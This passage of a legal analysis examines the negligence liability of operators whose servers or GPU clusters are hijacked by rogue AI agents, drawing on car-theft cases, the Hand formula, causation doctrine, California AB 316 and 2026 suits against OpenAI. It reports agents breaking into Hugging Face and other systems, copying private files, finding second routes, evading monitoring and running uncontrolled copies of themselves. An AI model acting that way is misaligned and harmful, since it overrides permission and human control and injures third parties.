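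Section 19 seems more promising for the hospital. It provides that conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of a third party, and an official comment mentions making available the instrument that the third party uses. A hijacked server is such an instrument. But Heverly notes that the comment's examples involve people who knew they were handing something over, such as someone who lends a car, and the accounting firm did not know it was giving anyone the use of its server.

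Some state courts reject the Restatement's approach and weigh several factors instead. California's factors include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how heavy the burden of a duty would be, and whether insurance is available. In *Kubert v. Best*, a New Jersey court used similar factors to hold that someone who texts a driver may be liable for a resulting crash if the sender knew, or had special reason to know, that the driver would look at the text while driving. A court that followed that reasoning might want evidence that the operator knew its server was vulnerable.

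### Keys left in cars and bulldozers

The closest physical analogies are cases about people who left a vehicle where a stranger could start it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a truck owner's agent left the truck in a public alley in Washington with the key in the ignition switch. An unknown person drove it away and injured someone, and the court held the owner liable. A traffic ordinance required drivers to lock the switch. The court reasoned, in a passage later repeated in *Bullock v. Dahlstrom*, that the ordinance was meant to prevent such accidents, so breaking it was negligence.

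The facts were similar in the Supreme Court of California's *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), but the owner won. According to the complaint, Mary Stanley left her car unlocked on a San Francisco street with the key in it, and about fifteen minutes later a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. San Francisco, too, had an ordinance against leaving the key in a car, but by its terms it had no bearing on civil suits, so the court disregarded it.

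Apart from the ordinance, the majority found no duty. The parked car could hurt nobody until the thief moved it, and Stanley had no reason to expect a thief who drove badly. Lending the car to a friend would not have been negligent, even though lending a car makes it certain that somebody else will drive it and leaving the key in it only makes that possible. California also capped what an owner owed when a borrower crashed, so unlimited liability after a theft would have treated careless owners worse than willing lenders. The court left room for special circumstances, such as leaving a car in front of a school where children might tamper with it. The vote was four to three, and the dissenters would have let the motorcyclist present his evidence.

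In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the Supreme Court of California considered a case about a runaway bulldozer. A construction firm had parked two 26-ton bulldozers overnight on a mesa near San Diego. The local dealer had made a simple lock for them from a padlock and a metal sleeve. One bulldozer was locked, but there was evidence that the other had the padlock without the sleeve, which did not stop anyone from starting it. Three young men who had been drinking tried to start both and succeeded with the second. They drove it for up to half an hour, couldn't stop it, and abandoned it as it headed for a canyon. It crossed a freeway and went through a house, seriously injuring the people inside, before a retaining wall and a utility pole stopped it about a mile away.

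The court held that the firm had a duty to take reasonable care to keep meddlers from starting its bulldozers. People were known to climb on them, an untrained person might be unable to stop one, and an effective lock was simple. The young men's deliberate misconduct did not excuse the firm, because such misconduct was one of the reasons to lock the machine. A jury had found for the firm, but the trial judge ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that order without awarding damages to the injured families.

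California courts have reached different results for other vehicles. The Supreme Court of California found special circumstances in *Hergenrether v. East*, where the owner of a partly loaded two-ton truck meant to leave it for a long time in a rough neighbourhood. In a list of similar cases that Heverly cites, a car dealer's habit of leaving keys in the cars on the lot also qualified, but simply leaving the keys in a car in an unattended lot did not. FindLaw's *Carrera v. Maurice J. Sopp & Son* (2009) summarises an appeal in which the court found a duty after someone left a tow truck in a high-crime area with its key in the ignition.

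The Washington truck case and the San Francisco car case differ mainly in the ordinance, and statutes that set a security standard for computers could make a similar difference to an operator's liability. The car and bulldozer cases differ in how likely a stranger was to meddle with the machine and how much damage an ordinary meddler would do with it.

### Whether a GPU cluster is more like the car or the bulldozer

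Like the bulldozer, any computer that faces the internet is likely to be meddled with. That includes an internet-facing GPU cluster, a group of linked computers built around the data-centre processors that run large AI models. Scher, in *On Doing "Being Reasonable"* (2006), estimated that automated attacks would probably probe an exposed system several times a week or more. Twenty years later, an operator would struggle to claim that such an attack was a surprise.

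The car case's comparison with lending also fits servers poorly, because the average intruder is much more dangerous than the average customer. The court in that case assumed that a thief would probably drive about as well as a borrower. An operator could use the same reasoning to argue that leaving a cluster open to thieves is no worse than renting it to strangers, which cloud providers do every day without being negligent. But a paying customer has usually given a name and a means of payment, and has something to lose. An AI agent that has broken in has already gone beyond what anyone permitted, and nobody can sue it.

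The type of hardware mainly affects how much harm a takeover could cause. Unlike a small web server, a cluster could run a full copy of the agent's model that nobody outside can switch off. A cluster in that state closely resembles a bulldozer with no driver, and a court that accepted the comparison could impose a duty on cluster operators without imposing one on everyone who has a website.

One good objection is that the bulldozer wrecked a house by its own weight, while a cluster does no harm until someone uses it skilfully against a particular target. Another is that the special circumstances in the vehicle cases were unusual. If the internet counts as a high-crime area, the exception would cover every computer connected to it, and the general rule would no longer apply to any of them. A judge who wanted to avoid that result could follow the car case and leave the question to the legislature,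 as the Supreme Court of California did.

Heverly considers even the parked car a poor analogy. To match a hijacked computer, the attacker would have to hide under an idling car and throw rocks at people far away, while the owner noticed nothing wrong and could still drive it normally. The owner of a hijacked computer may be innocent because nothing seems wrong, but the harm can go on for longer for the same reason. Mary Stanley would have discovered the theft when she came back to an empty parking space, but an operator whose server still works has no such sign that it has been taken over.

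A leaked password is like a lost car key. In *Roberts v. Lane*, a car owner lost a set of keys and did not change the ignition lock, and the court refused to hold that this was negligence as a matter of law. Changing a password is free and takes about a minute, so an operator who knew that a password had leaked would have a weaker excuse than the car owner.

Distance might also protect some operators from liability. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, a truck apparently stolen from a business lot in Washington was in a collision many hours later, far away in Virginia. The court considered leaving the key in the truck too remote from the crash in time, place and circumstances. This reasoning is hard to apply to computers, because a hijacked server can harm somebody on another continent within seconds.

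### The "zombie" computers of 2000

Lawyers began asking these questions about computers in February 2000, when denial-of-service attacks took down Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN for one to three hours or more. A denial-of-service attack floods a website with so much fake traffic that real visitors cannot get through. The attackers sent the traffic from other people's computers, which they had broken into. Some of these machines, which commentators called zombies, belonged to universities.

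Bourque and Bell (2000), in *Dealing with Liability Risks to Owners of Computers*, warned clients that the owners of hijacked computers might be the only defendants victims could find who were able to pay. They expected a plaintiff to argue that the attackers had used well-known security holes, for which free or cheap fixes had existed for years. They found no reported case of this kind. The nearest was a threat by FirstNET, a British internet company, to sue Nike in Scotland after hijackers redirected visitors from Nike's web address to a protest site on FirstNET's servers. FirstNET blamed Nike's security for the flood of traffic.

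Bourque and Bell predicted that owners would rely on *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, a classic case on duty. A railway employee helped a passenger onto a moving train, and the passenger dropped a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which hit a woman standing some distance away. The majority held that the railway had not been negligent towards *her*, because a duty extends only to people whom the defendant could foresee harming. The dissenters thought that everyone owes care to the world at large. An operator can foresee that an intruder will attack somebody from its server, but usually has no idea whom. On a strict reading of the majority's view, the hospital attacked from the server could be in the same position as the woman by the scales. Bourque and Bell thought a plaintiff could answer that widespread publicity had made such attacks foreseeable to any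 owner.

Kenneally (2001), in *Stepping on the Digital Scale*, set out several possible grounds for a duty, including foreseeability, the enormous cost of attacks, the victim's reliance on the defendant's security, and the defendant's promise to provide it. The last two help customers more than strangers. A tenant relies on the landlord's locks, but the hospital had never heard of the accounting firm and so did not rely on its security.

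The National Research Council's *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection and the Law* (2003) stated that service providers then owed no legal duty to unrelated downstream parties, and that no American court had addressed liability for failing to secure a network. It suggested that a court creating such a duty would have to consider public policy, the foreseeability of the harm, the defendant's ability to reduce the risk, and whether the defendant was best placed to prevent it.

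The same analysis treated an operator's knowledge as especially important. Courts had held that online services could be liable for copyright infringement by their users if they knew about it and let it continue. The National Research Council considered it a reasonable extension of those cases to hold operators liable for security problems they knew about and did nothing to fix. Under that approach, the accounting firm would be much more likely to be held liable after the hospital's complaint reaches it on Thursday afternoon. The duty would resemble the notice rule, but a court would develop it from existing law.

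### What happened to the lawsuits

A few victims have sued. On 1 February 2001, a denial-of-service attack crippled C.I. Host, a Texas web-hosting company with 90,000 customers. According to an account in TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible*, the company sued, claiming that the defendants had either attacked it or allowed someone else to. The defendants replied that they were also victims of a hacker. A Texas judge issued a temporary restraining order that shut down three of the web servers involved until the defendants proved they had fixed the vulnerabilities. The case moved to federal court but never went to trial, so there was no verdict on whether the owners owed C.I. Host anything.

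In C.I. Host, the judge ordered the owners of the hacked machines to fix their servers but did not order them to pay for the damage, although the case is sometimes treated as the start of liability for hacked machines. Such an order could still help a victim. If a judge had issued one on Thursday, the hospital would have avoided most of the $1 million it lost between then and Saturday, and the judge would not have needed to decide who was to blame.

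TaoSecurity also describes a suit by Exigent, an American software company, against a German university and a Swedish internet firm. An intruder had stolen Exigent's source code from a US Navy laboratory, apparently by way of a computer at the university. Scher recounts that in 2006 a law firm in the Washington area sued IBM because someone was allegedly using servers at an IBM site in North Carolina to attack the firm. IBM asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law firm had not shown that anyone had broken into either organisation's systems.

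It is hard to establish whether any court has since made the owner of a hacked machine pay a downstream victim. Heverly still treated the question as open in 2020 and argued mainly by analogy to stolen cars and text messages. A well-known judgment against an owner would have been a much better starting point, which suggests that there was none by then. But settlements and unreported trial rulings are hard to find, so the lack of a famous case doesn't prove that every owner has won.

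### A duty that depends on computing power

Heverly proposes that courts decide which owners owe the duty mainly by how much computing and networking power the attacker got from them. Large operators would owe victims reasonable security. People with a laptop and a phone would owe it only if their machines played a significant part in the damage, which would normally happen only when the target was small too. For owners in between, courts would use other doctrines to end weak cases early. Courts would also consider the purpose of the connection, so a business would be more likely to owe a duty than a private person with the same equipment.

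The proposal responds to the number of machines in a denial-of-service attack. One network of hijacked computers had about 1.9 million machines, and a single attack in 2016 used more than 145,000 devices, many of them webcams and video recorders. It would be absurd to make the owner of one webcam pay for the whole attack. Heverly mentions 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the computers in an attack as possible thresholds for a duty, but hesitates to choose one.

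AI takeovers fit this proposal only partly. A flood of traffic does damage in proportion to its size, so an owner's share of the machines is a fair measure of the owner's share of the harm. An agent that breaks into a hospital may need only one modest server, because the damage comes from the agent's capabilities. The accounting firm's server would then supply all of the attack's computing power, but that would be very little. The firm would have a duty if courts looked at its share, but probably not if they looked at the amount of power.

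The proposal works better for GPU clusters, whose operators have a lot of computing power, usually run a business, and can afford staff who understand security. A court could impose a duty on them more easily than on other operators whose computers an AI system might take over. That conclusion depends on extending an argument about floods of traffic to a different danger, and no court is known to have adopted even the original argument.

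### The rule against recovering purely financial losses

Even if a hospital established that the operator owed it a duty, the economic loss rule could still defeat its claim. Courts applying the rule generally refuse negligence damages for financial losses unless the victim also suffered personal injury or property damage. The rule keeps a single accident from leading to claims from everyone whose business it disrupted.

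Suppose the agent only locked the hospital's staff out of their appointment system. The hospital would lose a great deal of revenue but suffer no damage to its equipment, so the rule might defeat its whole claim. If the agent also ruined the controls of a scanner, the hospital could claim for the scanner and for the income it lost because the scanner was out of use. A patient harmed because the attack delayed an operation would have a claim for physical injury, which the rule would not bar.

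Damage to data is harder to classify. Heverly expects courts to treat an attack that stops a server from working as physical harm, and relies on *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*. In that case, a judge allowed eBay's claim against a company whose automated searches put a load on eBay's servers. But eBay was suing for trespass, which concerns interference with someone else's property, and a judge in a negligence case need not use the same definition of harm. The trespass cases also give little help to a victim whose servers keep running. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, the court found no trespass because the unwanted emails had not affected Intel's servers. An agent that quietly copies private files, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face, may also leave the servers working normally.

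Scholars disagree about how strong the rule is. The National Research Council wrote that many courts were beginning to reject it, citing *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail*. In that case, a fire caused by a railway accident interrupted a nearby airline's business without damaging its property, and the New Jersey Supreme Court let the airline sue. Heverly, writing 17 years later, regards such decisions as a limited exception in a long history of courts refusing such claims. Butler (2017), in *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, describes a draft Restatement that imposes no general duty to avoid accidentally causing financial loss but lets courts recognise one in particular situations. Butler therefore thinks claims over hacked devices could succeed, although these are claims against the manufacturers that sold the devices, not against their owners.

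Even the New Jersey decision may not help the hospital much. It protects "particularly foreseeable plaintiffs", such as an airline next to the railway, but the hospital is no closer to the accounting firm's server than any other organisation on the internet. The financial-loss rule may therefore be a better defence for the operator of a hijacked computer than the lack of a duty, because so many cyberattacks cost money without breaking anything.

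### The cost of reasonable care

If the firm had a duty, the hospital would next have to prove a breach, meaning that the firm's security fell short of reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose and damaged other vessels. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss.

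For a server, P is best read as how much the precaution would lower the probability of harm. In the invented figures below, a takeover would cost outsiders $3 million.

| Precaution | Cost (B) | Reduction in the chance of harm (P) | Expected loss avoided (P × L) | Negligent to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a guessable password | $50 | 0.1 percentage points | $3,000 | Yes |
| Install the portal fix two months sooner | $600 | 0.2 points | $6,000 | Yes |
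| Limit which outside addresses the server can contact | $2,500 | 0.1 points | $3,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Pay for round-the-clock monitoring for a year | $60,000 | 0.4 points | $12,000 | No |

Monitoring would prevent more harm than any other measure in the table, but on these figures a small firm is not negligent for doing without it.

The answer for the portal fix is uncertain because the formula uses the loss a sensible operator would have expected beforehand, not the $3 million the hospital actually lost. Most hijacked small servers presumably do far less harm. If the average loss were $100,000, installing the fix sooner would avoid only $200 of expected loss, and the firm would not be negligent for leaving it out. Nobody has good figures for either P or L, so in practice lawyers would argue about them through expert witnesses, before a jury that knew about the $3 million loss.

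The National Research Council asked, but did not answer, whether a company that looks for fixes once a month is negligent if someone breaks into its servers three weeks after a fix came out. The formula can also help with this question. In the table, leaving the portal unfixed for 60 days costs outsiders $6,000 in expected losses, or about $100 a day. If an emergency repair costs $1,800 more than waiting for routine maintenance, it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 18 days, so a company that waited three weeks was slightly too slow. If attacks became five times as likely, the limit would fall to less than four days. The National Research Council also notes that a fix can open a new hole on a particular company's systems. A few days of testing may therefore be part of reasonable care.

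Courts also look at what other operators do, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no radios to receive the weather warning. Judge Hand held the owners liable even though most tugs didn't carry radios yet, and wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A court could reach the same conclusion about an industry in which most firms leave their servers unpatched for months.

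An early example involving computers is the contract dispute *Cyber Promotions v. Apex Global Information Services* (1997). An internet provider had cut off a customer after hostile traffic aimed at that customer overwhelmed its network. The judge ordered the provider to restore service, apparently because it had not hired a security expert or taken other measures that reputable providers used. Scher warns that a plaintiff can also use a company's own security policy as evidence against it if the company promised there to install fixes quickly and then didn't.

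### Known flaws, unknown flaws and AI attackers

An operator who leaves a known flaw open for months is in the weakest legal position. The software's maker has already announced the danger and released a fix, so B is small and a court can easily find P substantial. Scher compares such an operator to a landlord who ignores complaints about a dark entrance where muggers could hide. An intruder who uses a flaw that nobody else has discovered is more like a burglar with the best tools available, and the operator has no fix to install.

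A firm may still be negligent if the flaw was unknown, because the flaw may explain how the agent got in but not how it could do so much damage. The firm could have limited which outside addresses the server could contact, or noticed that the server was suddenly attacking a hospital. Scher thought in 2006 that failing to notice one's own servers flooding another network could already count as negligence. The hospital would still have to prove causation by showing that such a precaution would have stopped the attack.

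AI attackers strengthen the case for some precautions and weaken it for others. If agents can search the whole internet for weak servers with little effort, the probability of harm (P) rises, and precautions that were once optional become worth their price. But the value of each precaution depends on how much it lowers P. A strong, unique password stops an agent from guessing it almost as well as it stops a human, and patching a vulnerability blocks both. A monitoring system that a capable agent can avoid is worth less than before, so the formula gives operators less reason to pay for it. Reasonable care would therefore involve taking basic precautions much faster, and perhaps dropping some expensive measures that no longer work.

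The evidence so far is mostly about those basic things. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed relied on simple techniques, and newer Claude models did far better than older ones in the replication tests by Air and colleagues. Those tests cannot give a value for P, because the researchers told the agents to attack and chose easy targets. They do suggest that a simple weakness that once went unexploited for months, because few attackers got round to it, is now riskier to leave unfixed.

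Defenders can use AI too. If an inexpensive tool could find unknown flaws in the accounting firm's portal, "nobody knew about it" would be a weaker excuse, since the firm could have found out. Few small businesses may use such a tool yet, but Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios when few tugboats carried them. A court would have to decide when the tool had become cheap and reliable enough that not using it was careless, and operators would not know the answer until someone had lost a lawsuit.

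The right level of care also depends on who runs the computer. The National Research Council describes a company that required staff to reconfigure a certain model of router before connecting it, because the manufacturer shipped it in an insecure state. A summer intern who had not heard of the policy plugged one in, and a hacker got into the company's network within 30 seconds. It is reasonable to expect a company to train its interns, but much less reasonable to expect a schoolteacher who runs a chemistry wiki to follow security bulletins and install fixes within four days. A court could fairly ask little more of the teacher than to use a hosting service that installs fixes automatically, or to take the wiki offline once nobody maintains it.

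## Causation, and how the damages would be divided

If a court decided that the accounting firm owed the hospital a duty and was too slow to fix its portal, the hospital would still have to show that the delay caused its losses. American courts divide causation into two parts. Factual cause is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Proximate cause, which the Restatement (Third) calls scope of liability, is whether the defendant should be liable for the harm when other people or events also contributed to it.

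### If the agent would have used another server

Under the but-for test, the main test for factual cause, carelessness caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, explains how to apply the test. The court identifies the injury and the careless conduct, imagines that the defendant had taken just enough care and all else was the same, and asks whether the victim would have escaped the injury. The victim has to show that this is more likely than not. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian can therefore argue that he could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed.

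The accounting firm could similarly argue that even if it had installed the fix, an agent searching the internet for that flaw might have found another unfixed server within minutes and attacked the hospital from there. If so, on a literal reading of the test, the firm's delay made no difference and the hospital loses.

The hospital could reply that its injury was the particular attack that came through this server on that day. An attack from elsewhere might have started later, after the hospital had improved its own defences, or a more alert operator might have cut it short. The hospital could add that, if the court accepted the firm's argument, every operator with a badly secured server could point to all the others, and victims would recover nothing because so many operators were careless.

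Courts already avoid a similar result when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Section 27 of the Restatement treats each fire as a cause. The rule doesn't quite fit the accounting firm's case, because the AI never used the other servers to attack anyone, but that difference hardly strengthens the firm's excuse.

A court would probably want evidence that the agent had a real alternative, and that evidence may be hard to get. In the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI's records show that agents fetched the same private file by a second route within a day, so the open container may not have been a but-for cause of that loss. Equivalent records may not be available for an untethered agent.

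Each of two careless parties can also escape liability because of the other's carelessness. Robertson describes *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), in which a company rented out a car with no brakes and the driver, who didn't know that, never pressed the pedal. The court cleared the rental company because working brakes would not have helped when the driver didn't use them. The same reasoning would excuse the driver, since pressing the pedal would not have stopped the car.

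The same could happen if the accounting firm had switched off its security alerts and the contractor it paid to read them was not reading them anyway. The legal scholar William Prosser suggested making each party pay for destroying the victim's claim against the other, but Robertson finds little support for this idea among academics and even less among judges.

### Attacks that no single machine was needed for

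The but-for test works badly when an agent uses many machines at once. Suppose it floods the hospital's booking system with traffic from 200 hijacked hosts, and any 120 of them would have been enough to take the system offline. Each operator can truthfully say that the system would have gone down even without that operator's server. If the agent instead relays its commands through ten servers in turn, securing any one of them would have broken that route, although the agent might have built another.

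One way courts have gotten around the problem is to treat defendants who acted together as a single cause. If eight boys play a dangerous rock-throwing game and a rock hits a bystander, each boy is responsible even if no one knows who threw it. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), a New York court stretched this to 26 mill owners who had each put a trivial amount of pollution into a creek and together made it stinking and useless. The owners had no agreement, but the court was willing to infer one because each knew that the others were doing the same and knew what the result would be.

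Operators of hijacked servers are much less like the boys or the mill owners, since they normally don't know that their servers are sending anything. The analogy becomes reasonable if an operator leaves its server running after someone has told it that the server is part of an attack. *Warren* therefore supports something like the notice rule more than the weak-security rule.

Robertson also describes cases in which each of several wrongdoers caused some of a victim's injuries, but nobody can tell who caused which. Many courts then treat each wrongdoer as a cause of all the injuries. This would help a hospital that suffered several intrusions from several servers and cannot tell which losses came from which server. It would also give operators a reason to keep good logs, because an operator that can prove its server did only one small thing has grounds to pay only for the resulting harm.

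### When another wrongdoer relieves the operator

An intervening act, even a crime, does not automatically relieve a careless defendant of liability. Under section 29 of the Restatement, as set out in Open Casebook's online law textbook *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, defendants are liable only for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct careless. Section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or somebody's independent act also contributed to the harm. A Colorado appeals court took this approach in a case about an injured rescuer, according to a later opinion published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024). The appeals court reasoned that a criminal act does not break the causal chain if the act was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected.

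It therefore matters why leaving the portal unfixed was careless. The firm would argue that the fix was meant to protect its clients' tax records, and that an attack on a hospital is a different risk. That argument is weak, because people have used hijacked computers against strangers for more than 25 years. It gets stronger the less the agent's conduct resembles ordinary hacking. If the agent ran a copy of its model on the server and the copy persuaded a pensioner to hand over her savings, a court might well decide that this danger is not what makes late patching careless.

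British judges have tended to treat the same problem as one of duty, and have been less willing to blame the person whose property a wrongdoer used. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987). Littlewoods bought a disused cinema in Dunfermline, Scotland, in May 1976 and planned to replace it with a supermarket. Young people got in, and in July they started a fire that badly damaged a nearby café and church. The owners of both sued Littlewoods and lost.

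Lord Brandon accepted that Littlewoods had to take reasonable care to keep the cinema from endangering its neighbours. But nobody had told Littlewoods or the police about the intruders, so the company could not reasonably have foreseen a fire. Lord Griffiths added that only a 24-hour guard was likely to have prevented the fire. He said the building contained nothing inherently dangerous and was much like tens of thousands of other empty premises. He was also suspicious of arguments that link one foreseeable possibility to the next until a disaster looks probable.

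Some of this helps an operator. The guard resembles round-the-clock monitoring, which a small firm would not have to provide under the *Carroll Towing* formula, and one unpatched server looks much like any other. The hospital's case also rests on a chain of possibilities, in which an intruder finds the server, gets in, wants to attack somebody and succeeds. But installing a free fix is much easier than guarding a building day and night, and an operator whose logs show attempted break-ins every week knows more than Littlewoods did. An operator would also find it harder to argue that a GPU cluster contains nothing dangerous.

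A summary of the case, *Maloco v Littlewoods; Smith v Litlewoods*, quotes the principle that there is no general duty to prevent third parties from deliberately causing damage, and reports Lord Mackay's view that the more unpredictable the conduct, the more probable the loss must be before a court can call it reasonably foreseeable. However, Building Law Monthly's *Liability for Acts of a Third Party* describes a 2006 decision involving Woolworths, in which an English judge held that a duty could arise over a fire started by a third party even without a warning or earlier fires in the area.

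### Whether an agent counts as a person, a force of nature or a malfunction

These rules were made for cases involving vandals and thieves, not AI agents. Krook writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that the law currently treats AI as software or property, which cannot form a guilty mind. Krook mainly discusses criminal law, where this can leave nobody responsible for a harm. In a negligence claim against an operator, a judge would have to decide which older category the agent's conduct most resembles.

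If the judge treated the agent's act like a person's deliberate act, the operator could rely on the court's reluctance in *Littlewoods* to hold people liable for the wrongs of others. The hospital would object that the principle doesn't cover the agent because it is not legally a "third party".

If the agent were compared to a force of nature, the operator could no longer rely on that principle. A builder who leaves a crane unsecured before a forecast gale can't escape liability by blaming the wind, and automated attacks are now fairly constant on the internet. The operator would have to argue that this agent was more like a freak storm, perhaps because it used a previously unknown flaw.

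A malfunction would draw attention to the developer as the maker of a defective product. The operator would then be like a landowner with a broken crash barrier when a lorry's brakes fail. The lorry's manufacturer may be liable for the fault, but that doesn't excuse the landowner if the barrier was supposed to stop runaway vehicles. The operator would have another defendant to share the damages with, but would not necessarily avoid liability.

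Under section 34, the choice between natural force and independent act should make little difference to whether an American operator is liable, because the same limit applies to both. The choice could matter more in Britain, and it matters in both countries when a court divides the damages.

Another argument is that agents are too unpredictable for anyone to be liable for what they do. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reports a suggestion that a learning machine's behaviour could be a superseding cause, which is an intervening force strong enough to relieve a careless defendant of liability. But a harm can be foreseeable even when the method is not. The accounting firm could not have predicted which commands the agent would run, any more than it could have predicted a human intruder's commands, but it could have predicted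 that whoever got into its server might use it to attack somebody else.

### Foreseeability after July 2026

Lawyers who commented on the 2026 incidents mostly discussed developers, and several thought that foreseeability would soon be easier to prove. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that plaintiffs should have little trouble proving it now that such attacks have begun. He warned that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not (AFP report in The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). The Indian Express similarly concluded in an explainer that the more often agents break into systems, the easier it becomes to argue that a break-in was foreseeable.

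The point also applies to operators, with some differences. Human attackers had long made it obvious that somebody might hijack a server, so an operator did not need to know about AI agents to foresee it. The publicity of 2026 is more relevant to whether an operator could foresee the scale and speed of what might follow. It is also more useful against a company with a security team than against somebody who runs a hobby wiki and doesn't follow technology news. The attacks of 2000 were widely publicised too, but no line of successful lawsuits is known to have followed.

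Legal experts cited by The Indian Express thought a victim might be able to sue the company an agent had breached, as well as the agent's developer or deployer. The examples given are mainly of people who already deal with the breached company, such as customers whose data got out, so their claims would be easier than a stranger's. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share of liability when their choices contribute to the harm. The accounting firm did not choose to host a model, and its only relevant choice was to put off an update.

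### Why hacking law is a poor route against a hacked operator

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a criminal law, but one of its provisions also lets victims sue (Doyle, *Cybercrime*, Congressional Research Service). The hospital has an obvious reason to sue under it, because an unauthorised intrusion has certainly taken place.

The Act is hard to apply to the accounting firm because it is aimed at the intruder. The first offence in the official text, govinfo's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, concerns a person who has "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization". The firm did not access the hospital's computers, and did not know that anything else was doing so from its server. Carelessly failing to keep an intruder out is very different from intending to break in. If anything, the firm has a claim under the Act as a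 victim of the first break-in.

Intent is a problem even in a suit against a developer. According to The Indian Express, several law firms told their clients that no court had yet decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion. On 5 August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in claiming that Perplexity's AI agents had violated the Act by covertly accessing private customer accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on cases where an agent isn't acting for anyone.

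A complaint against OpenAI offers one way to meet a knowledge requirement. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued the company in a California court on 29 September 2026, partly under the state's computer-access law. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group alleges the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The group cites OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber guardrails and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. An operator whose computer was hijacked has made no comparable decisions. The closest equivalent would be an operator that learned of the attack and left its server on, but it would only have tolerated somebody else's intrusion.

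### Whether AB 316 covers a hijacked operator

A California statute bars defendants from arguing as a defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The governor approved it in October 2025, according to the text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. AGORA's collection of AI laws includes the full wording under *California AB 316* (2025).

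The accounting firm did not develop or modify the agent that took over its computers, and on any natural reading did not use it either. It shouldn't matter that the firm has an AI bookkeeping assistant, because the statute concerns the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The case would be harder if the assistant and the attacking agent ran on the same model. A victim could then argue that the firm "used" the AI in question, and the statutory definition does not settle whether that means the model or the particular agent. It would also be harder to rule out use by the homeowner in Arbel and colleagues' story, who authorised an assistant that brought in other agents.

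An operator whose computers were hijacked can therefore probably still argue in California that the AI acted by itself, while the agent's developer cannot. Being outside AB 316 is of limited help to the operator, because the statute doesn't make anyone liable and the operator is still subject to the ordinary rule that a foreseeable intruder is no excuse. The statute also takes little away from developers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, reports no known case of a defendant winning with the autonomy argument. Its one example of an attempt is Air Canada, which was ordered to pay $812.02 after telling a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

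TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about the AI's behaviour. The final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". A developer that can't blame its agent can therefore still blame operators whose weak security let the agent in, which could bring those operators into lawsuits that didn't originally include them.

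### The lawsuits against OpenAI

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for damages, OpenAI could try to make such an argument, assigning part of the fault to Hugging Face itself and part to the Modal customer whose open container the agents used to launch the attack. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents used two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software. One exposed local files, including credentials, and the other let the agents run their own code. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he has no plans to sue.

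The two main suits over the attack seek to change OpenAI's behaviour, so neither is likely to decide how much a launchpad's operator should pay. LASST wants an injunction and claims that it was itself harmed because it diverted staff and resources to deal with the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes that Hugging Face is not involved in the suit. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" in a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

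California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the other suit on 16 November 2026. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes it as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. The state wants court-ordered changes, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The suit names two OpenAI entities and includes 100 placeholders for defendants the state may add later. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

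The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint, but it won't help anyone who later claims that such an attack was unforeseeable. A ruling for the state would still be of little use in deciding whether operators are liable, because OpenAI knew what its agents could do and what it had asked them to do, while the customer with the open container knew neither.

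### Dividing $10 million among 200 operators
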